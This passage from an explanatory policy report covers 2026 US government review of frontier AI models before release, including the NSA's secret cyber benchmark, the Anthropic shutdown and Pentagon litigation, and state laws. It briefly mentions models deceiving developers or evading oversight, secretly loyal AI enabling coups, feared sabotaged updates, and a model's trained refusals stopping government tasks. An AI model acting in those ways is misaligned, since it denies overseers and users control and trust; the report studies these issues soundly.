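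The dates for Mythos Preview suggest that Sacks was right about the delay. A 30-day window before the April 7 launch would have opened on March 8, twelve days after Anthropic's staff got the model. A 90-day window would have opened on January 7, almost seven weeks before they got it, so Anthropic would have had to postpone the launch. Even 30 days would have been tight, because some early customers got the model within 30 days after the staff did.

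Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for testing how well a model can hack, and to decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the companies that make such models.

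The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. It is slightly unclear whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model, though most commentators assume it means applying it. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a right to be consulted about the design of the system, but the NSA director is not required to consult it on the determination. The order does not mention CAISI.

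The tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that tended to deceive its developers, would be covered only if it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a longer shift in the focus of federal policy, from whether AI systems behave as people intend to whether they are secure against attack.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. It can then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it, and work with officials to choose those partners. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer two days and still follow the order. The period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not limit how long the company's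 own staff can use the model first.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the framework mainly as a way to give trusted partners early access to models so they can strengthen their defenses. This makes the framework more like Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for selected defenders, than a safety inspection. The order does not describe what happens if the government finds something alarming during its 30 days.

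Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation of technology, pointed out that a company has no say in the first step of the voluntary program. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." The NSA can assess a model whether or not its developer takes part, and it shares the result only "as appropriate".

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means only that the section does not create a power to license, which is narrower than the ban on licensing that several news reports described. Officials keep whatever powers they already have under other laws, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

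### CAISI and the order to stop publishing

On June 9 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Gizmodo, summarizing the report, attributed the instruction to growing concern that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on June 26 in a letter to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that published results help private groups that also test models, and that CAISI had warned businesses in its public reports about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish its results.

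Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. His best example is the DeepSeek reports, because CAISI could download those models like anyone else and had no company secrets to protect. A general ban on publishing would have stopped those reports as well as reports on unreleased American models, where the case for secrecy is stronger. However, the letter relies on the *Journal* for its claim that the ban existed, and does not establish how broad it was.

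### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 letter

Anthropic had released Fable 5, the limited version of Mythos 5, only days before the Commerce Department intervened. On June 12, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a letter about the two models. Anthropic disabled both worldwide.

The ninety-minute deadline appears in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing for records of the government's decisions. The filing cites a complaint by Legion LegalTech, a company that sued the government on June 23. Both litigants have a reason to make the episode sound abrupt, but the dates agree with other accounts. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never used its export powers to control access to a model.

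American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A company that serves millions of people over the Internet cannot easily check each user's nationality, which may be why Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, including Americans.

Parts of the NSA were among the users who lost access to Mythos 5 for a time, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organizations, which the department did not name. It lifted the controls completely on June 30, and the models were available again the next day.

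The government had far more authority over a released model than the June 2 order implied, and it could use that authority within an afternoon. That speed can be useful if a model on general sale turns out to be much more dangerous than its maker believed, because a rulemaking would take too long. But an emergency power is easier to trust when the official who used it later explains why. Protect Democracy complains that the administration has disclosed almost nothing about how it makes these decisions. Without an explanation, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed a problem by June 30 or the officials had changed their minds.

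### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. After it showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, officials asked it to begin with a small group. About 20 companies got access that day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the limited release as "bad news".

OpenAI's statement described the companies as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which might mean only that OpenAI had sent officials a list. But Stratfor, a political risk firm, wrote that the government had vetted them. It also quoted OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale that month.

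OpenAI lost about two weeks, which is short compared with the four to eight weeks between its releases earlier in the year. For much of the delay, GPT-5.6's most capable competitors were also off the market. A court could in principle review the legal instrument the government had used with Anthropic, but the government issued no public order to OpenAI, so customers and rivals had nothing to challenge. OpenAI could have refused, but it was deciding two weeks after the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's best models.

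### The framework nobody published

The officials met their August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework, and the White House confirmed this two days later. It would not describe the contents or name anyone who had seen them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 it met with companies including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia to show them the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House agreed to the arrangement, but that smaller laboratories were unhappy about rules they could not read.

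An unnamed White House official said the framework was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Allied governments were in the same position as the public, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

The known details of the framework come from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". This definition may be wider than the order's, since a national security risk need not involve hacking, or it may be a loose summary of the same test.

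According to press reports collected in Protect Democracy's filing, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review and log every use, and its employees' access would be restricted. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. A company's staff normally use a new model for weeks before launch, and the order itself doesn't address that use. The framework would slow internal deployment as well as release if the restriction means that most staff have to stop, but would change very little if the company only has to keep a list of who has permission, and nobody outside the process can check which it is.

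### Open-weight models

The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting such a model once it is released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A source said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that.

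This reasonably explains why the framework could not do much about Chinese laboratories, whose leading models are nearly all open-weight, but not why an American company that planned to publish its parameters should be exempt. Early review would be more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, since the company cannot withdraw it after release. The Commerce Department could get Fable 5 switched off in an afternoon because Anthropic still controlled every copy.

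Officials themselves seem to have had doubts about excluding open-weight models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that at the August 4 meeting they said they were considering whether to include them after all. Unless they do, the government's lead over potential attackers lasts only until an open-weight model catches up, which was taking six to seven months for cyber skills.

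### The NSA as tester and user

In late August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. He did not name the companies the agency was talking to or confirm that any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it against classified networks. Only some of these would help the agency judge whether a model was safe to release.

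The government had given the agency reasons to want models for its own work. On June 5, three days after the executive order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that told defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The *New York Times* reported, according to Defense One, that the NSA was already using versions of Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

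The NSA decides which models count as covered, may receive them up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, and has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers. Setting a low threshold for coverage would give it early access to more models. Its hackers could also use a model during those 30 days to exploit flaws that trusted partners would later repair. There is no evidence that the NSA has used the review in this way. The executive order allows for limits on how the government may use a model during the review, which could rule out such use, but any such limits are in the framework that the White House will not publish.

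Other agencies might balance the NSA, but CISA, the one best placed to do so, is weak. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, notes that in addition to its staff cuts, CISA had lost nearly all of its senior career officials and had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

### Thirty records withheld

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It asked for the text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the arrangement. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the executive order created to coordinate the repair of software flaws found with AI. Separately, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

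The government's first response, in September, was 132 pages from the White House science office. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes pictures of page after page of gray boxes. Marcus could learn little from the response except that the science office's director and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides then agreed on a narrower list of documents. In a letter dated October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director said that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November. The letter came with an index, which the law requires so that a court can assess each refusal. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release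 Review Framework* (2026) describes what it lists:

| Record | Date | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | Internal advice |
| 27 emails and a letter, or similar, telling AI laboratories which trusted partners were cleared | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the same law; confidential business information |

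The index's earliest message about trusted partners is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a few organizations. Officials were therefore clearing early customers more than a month before the framework existed, and they were still doing so in mid-September. The government justifies the secrecy by saying it derived the names from confidential customer lists that the cyber director's office had received. This suggests that a company submitted names and officials approved them, a stronger role for officials than OpenAI's wording implied in June.

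The draft order of May 24 is the only record the government identified about the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The draft predates the signed order by nine days and the letter to Anthropic by almost three weeks.

The national security claim is also hard to reconcile with what officials said that summer. The exemption applies to classified information, and the cyber director's office wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified, and staff had gone through it with companies. Officials may have classified it later, or the August remark may have been careless. A court could order the government to explain, but as of early November Bot Mutiny had found no ruling.

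### How much of this needs to be secret

The NSA is a natural choice for testing how well a model can hack, because its staff have hacked by hand for decades. It also knows things that no civilian tester does, such as which weaknesses foreign intelligence services are looking for and how well classified networks would hold up. It can work quickly because its staff already have clearances and secure computers. Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class".

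There are also good reasons to keep the test questions secret. If a developer's training data includes the questions, a model's score no longer measures its ability. A published test of attacks on power stations would also help attackers. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a sturdier foundation than President Biden's 2023 order provided.

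But this argument justifies withholding only the questions and perhaps the threshold, not the rules of the process. The government could tell companies how long a review lasts, who decides, what it may do with the model in the meantime and how to object to the result without revealing the questions. Other governments publish more. Within a week of Mythos Preview's launch, Britain's AI Security Institute reported how often the model completed the institute's simulated attacks, without giving instructions for carrying them out.

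Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises technology companies, warned in June that developers might not know in advance whether their models would be covered. Federal agencies normally publish a proposed standard for comment before it applies, but the NSA's criteria will not go through that process. Even the voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s gave authors an explanation, as far as the NSA could provide one, and a committee to appeal to. The executive order provides neither, and its last section states that it creates no right enforceable in court.

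The secrecy creates practical problems for the tests. Ropes & Gray expects foreign developers to hesitate before handing a model to an American intelligence agency for a classified evaluation. The Congressional Research Service points to other weaknesses: a developer can decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find the important risks, and a government store of sensitive details about many models would be an attractive target for spies.

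Secrecy makes favoritism the hardest objection to answer. A company that becomes a trusted partner can use the best model before its competitors can, including to repair its own software. Just Security, an online law journal, suggests looking at how such arrangements give power to the industry and the White House together, instead of assuming they restrain the industry. The large companies that attended the August meetings know the rules and had a chance to discuss them. A start-up with a strong new model would have to learn them from its rivals or from the press.

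The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes a hypothetical case in which the White House gives one political party early access before an election but not the other. Nobody has shown that officials have favored a partner for a bad reason. But the government has withheld both the list of partners and the criteria for choosing them, so outsiders couldn't distinguish honest selection from favoritism.

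### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, made the best-known case against the arrangement in the think tank's August paper, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps did. In his account, the government first punished one company by taking its models off the market. A second company then agreed to hold its model back and waited for permission. Finally, the administration wrote secret rules for everyone else and called them voluntary.

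Others had already reached this conclusion, including people with different politics. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, described the order as a "de facto involuntary" approval system on June 26. Three days later, Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the request to OpenAI showed the government was not singling out Anthropic.

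Under a licensing system, a company may not release a product until an authority approves it, and it faces a penalty if it does so anyway. The GPT-5.6 release fits the first part of this definition well. OpenAI had a finished model and a launch date, officials asked it to wait, and it launched broadly when they agreed. The messages about trusted partners, which came to light after Conner wrote, also support his view. They suggest that officials cleared early customers for at least twelve weeks.

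The evidence for a penalty is weaker. Conner treats the June 12 letter as a punishment for not complying, but the framework was still seven weeks from completion, so Anthropic had no review to skip. The government may have been frightened by what Fable 5 could do, and Conner allows that the action may have been legitimate. The letter could still have worked as a threat, because it showed OpenAI what the Commerce Department could do, whatever the motive.

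It is also uncertain how much of this outlasted the summer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and the public does not know whether the government reviewed it first, for how long, or whether anyone asked for changes. Conner, the licensing system's leading critic, returned to the subject in October but could not find out basic facts about it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

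"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of late June and early July 2026, at least for the most capable closed models, and a plausible guess for the months since. The phrase may be too generous, because licenses usually come with published standards and a written decision. From 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission had to publish its safety advisers' reports and hold hearings on reactor licenses, and opponents could use both. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* used the phrase "shadow AI policy" for interventions in individual companies' affairs without clear rules. That description is closer to what outsiders have been able to observe.

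Whether the framework is voluntary or mandatory matters legally. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) objects in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that no statute authorizes it. A voluntary framework hardly needs one, since officials may ask companies for favors. But if companies have to take part, the lack of a statute is a serious problem, and the disclaimer in the executive order makes it worse. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure and court review, and members of Congress have introduced bills on the subject.

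A company could test Conner's description by declining the review and releasing a covered model on its own schedule, though it would be risking its most valuable product. If the Commerce Department then did nothing, Conner would be wrong about how the system now operates.

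## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and proposals for state control

The makers of early integrated circuits did not object to missiles, because missiles were their main market. An AI company sells mostly to civilians, so it can attach conditions to a military sale or refuse it.

Google joined Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone video program, as a subcontractor in 2017. It supplied machine learning software and engineers to help build a system that picked out vehicles and people, so that analysts had less footage to watch. Google said the work was for non-offensive uses. After the press reported the contract in March 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

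The Pentagon continued with other suppliers. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work and won a $480 million contract for its Maven system in 2024. The protest started a public debate about military AI that would otherwise not have happened, but it mainly changed which companies did the work. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

### The limits in Anthropic's contracts

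American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and attack a target without a person deciding to do so.

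Anthropic had no way to enforce these limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The limits had not been a problem for the Pentagon before. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

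That fall the two sides began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

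### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other business. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it.

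On the day of that meeting, Anthropic's staff first got access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than the models whose terms of use the Pentagon was disputing.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

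The written justification came afterwards, on March 2, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received it, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

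### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. The older law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in a federal district court in California. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review its use.

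In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. Everyone agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Lin (2026) stated in the order that it did not have to use Claude. The question was whether the government could go further. At the hearing, the government's lawyers had already retreated from Hegseth's announcement by conceding that military contractors could keep using Claude for unrelated work, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, which reproduces Lin's opinion.

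Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, though the company lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model after delivering it. By then the government had dropped its warning about interference during operations and was arguing instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it, and Michael did not explain in his memorandum why those tests would miss sabotage.

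On September 25, the appeals court ruled the opposite way under the 2018 law, two to one. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) holds that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and a disagreement over its use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

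The majority read "manipulate" as a neutral word, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by "nefarious actors". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling lets officials treat an openly negotiated license term as a security threat. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, and its members sell to the government.

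The judges split partly because the laws use different terms, and an American supplier fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary". They also gave different weight to the same events. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that one set of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the overseas operation, but the government identified no attempt to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

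The appeals court identified a real difficulty for a military buyer. Training, unlike a usage policy, can make a model refuse an order, and no test will reveal every request that a model might refuse. But this is true of any company's model, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI. The difficulty is therefore a better argument for testing every supplier's models than for excluding one supplier.

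Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, while Lin's order protects Anthropic from the wider boycott. Anthropic had told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

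The Pentagon had meanwhile been replacing Claude. In September it expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), about seven months after Hegseth's order. The Pentagon could replace one company's model in that time, but only with models from other companies.

### Who should set the limits

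The Pentagon's principle has a strong democratic basis. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut funding, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of a private company. A commander also needs to know before an operation that a tool will work. A supplier that can decide which lawful missions may use its product has a share of military authority without having been elected. Amodei accepted much of this, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

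"Lawful" can mean whatever government lawyers have concluded in secret. From 2006 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a reading of the law that the public did not learn about until a 2013 leak. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized the collection. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite that directive on its own. When courts and most of Congress cannot see what an agency is doing, a supplier's terms may be among the few outside limits on it.

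Limits set by a supplier are still weak. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it depended on officials to keep their word or on someone to report that they hadn't. The company could also relax its own limits, and it relaxed most of them during the negotiations, as Google did with its weapons pledge. A customer with several suppliers can also switch to another one. The dispute may have helped oversight most by putting the argument into court records and newspapers, where Congress could take it up. A law against the two uses would bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

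### Could the state have frontier AI first again?

With his threats, Hegseth tried to control a capability that the government could not supply itself. People who want more state control often call for "nationalization" or a "Manhattan Project", but these are different arrangements. A government could also compel or persuade companies to serve it without taking ownership.

| Arrangement | Who would have access | Who could stop it | What the public would learn |
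|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization: the state takes over existing laboratories | Government managers, and any agencies and customers they choose | The president; Congress, through laws and budgets | Possibly much less than now, if officials classify the work |
| A state-run project on the Manhattan model | Cleared staff and a few officials | The president; Congress, if enough members know | Very little until the government announces it |
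| Compulsory priority access | The company, then agencies ahead of other customers | The company, except for government orders; courts | That an order exists, if the company contests it openly |
| Close partnership | The company, then selected agencies | The company; the government, through contracts and other powers | What the company publishes, minus what the contracts keep secret |

Nationalization would immediately give the state the strongest models and, if they stayed, the people who understand them. It would probably need an act of Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay owners fairly for property it takes. At the price investors were offering in spring 2026, buying Anthropic alone could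 cost nearly as much as a year of American defense spending.

A new state-run laboratory would avoid the purchase but start behind the leading AI companies. It would also be harder to hide than the Manhattan Project was. To compete, it would need a large share of the world's advanced chips, which the companies have already ordered, and power-hungry data centers that satellites can see. It would have to hire from a small group of researchers who can earn far more elsewhere. The government could do all this with enough money, but the companies would keep improving their models while it built the laboratory.

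Hegseth threatened to compel access under the Defense Production Act. The Act clearly lets the government go ahead of other customers to buy something a company already sells. It is much less clear whether the Act lets the government make the company sell on different terms, or retrain a model to refuse less. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's usual terms of sale, and a court would have to decide whether a ban on certain uses is such a term. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court has ruled on this.

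Close partnership is the most similar to the current arrangement. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, links the Energy Department's laboratories and supercomputers with private AI companies. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the companies still own their models and use them first. But the government can stop a partner abruptly, as the Commerce Department showed with its June export-control order against Anthropic.

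### Arguments about a single project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. Its detailed proposals were closer to a partnership with industry, including long-term government contracts for AI and data center companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they need.

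Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading laboratories joining more or less voluntarily. He argued that start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that technology of such military importance needed a proper chain of command. Security is probably his best point, since a rival that steals a model gains the capability without the years of work. But state control would not guarantee security, since Soviet agents penetrated the Manhattan Project while the Army ran it.

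A single project could also slow down with less risk of being overtaken. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are so close that any of them would risk falling behind the others by pausing for a few months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If that gap held, a merged American project could spend up to seven months on safety work without losing its lead.

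The same seven-month lead would also give the project's leaders power over everyone else in the country. At METR's latest doubling time, it means AI that can complete tasks almost four times as long. Several companies now have comparable models, so none has that advantage over the others. A merged project would have no domestic rival, and whoever controlled it could use the lead against political opponents at home as well as foreign adversaries.

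In their 2024 essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought leaned against a single project, though they thought much depended on how its founders designed it. One of their main objections was concentration of power. They were also unsure that a single project would slow the race with China, because a national effort might make China try harder. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would see a bid for dominance coming and might sabotage it.

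In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and two colleagues explained why AI could make concentrated power more dangerous than it was in 1945. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI systems that do their jobs could remove this check, especially if someone had secretly trained the systems to be loyal to one person. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is relevant because a state-run laboratory would have no outside supplier to object to how the government used its models.

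Defenders of a national project can reply that a company with a long lead could misuse it too, and that its chief executive answers to even fewer people than a president does. Congress could divide control of a public project among several bodies, require reports and protect staff who raise concerns. It tried much of this with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had access and authority, but its members became enthusiasts for the program. A single project would make that problem harder to correct, because no comparable laboratory would have experts who could say the project was wrong.

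### The Super Intelligence Force

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, 2026, about a week after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

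This is closer to partnership than to nationalization. A president can tell a task force to coordinate agencies and recommend policy, but the task force would need money and legal authority from Congress to buy or build a laboratory. The list of groups to consult is broader than the list of those invited to the closed meetings on the White House's testing framework in August. However, consultation only lets those groups give their views. It doesn't give them a right to see a model or an official's reasons.

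Clayton's job as intelligence director also creates a conflict of interest. He coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which assesses and uses new models. If the task force proposes rules for government access to unreleased models, an advocate for the agencies that want to use those models will be in charge of writing the rules.

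## Laws that reach models before release

Few laws apply to an AI model while only its maker's staff use it, and Executive Order 14409 does not limit that use. Rules in California, New York and the European Union can give an authority some information about such a model, but none of them requires a company to submit the model for inspection before using it.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

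The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the bill's duties apply to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

These developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The framework must cover internal use, including the chance that a model will get around the developer's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

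The public cannot obtain these summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it deploys that model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. Giving it to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment. A company could therefore use a model internally for years without publishing anything about it.

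The law sets no minimum standard for the framework, but a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. For the smallest company that the law treats as large, the maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and signed amendments weakening it in March 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

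The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, mostly matches California's but gives the regulator a slightly larger role. A developer needs the regulator's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. The regulator is a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, which developers fund. Developers must also register with the office every two years, giving their names, owners and contacts, but the law does not require them to list their unreleased models.

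*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds the same weaknesses in both state laws. Each requires developers to cover in their frameworks how they review their safeguards when deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". Regulators receive summaries instead of test results, and the laws give them no way to verify the summaries.

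A quarterly summary can also come too late. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before its launch. If internal use begins at a random point in a 91-day reporting cycle, the chance that a summary falls due within 42 days is

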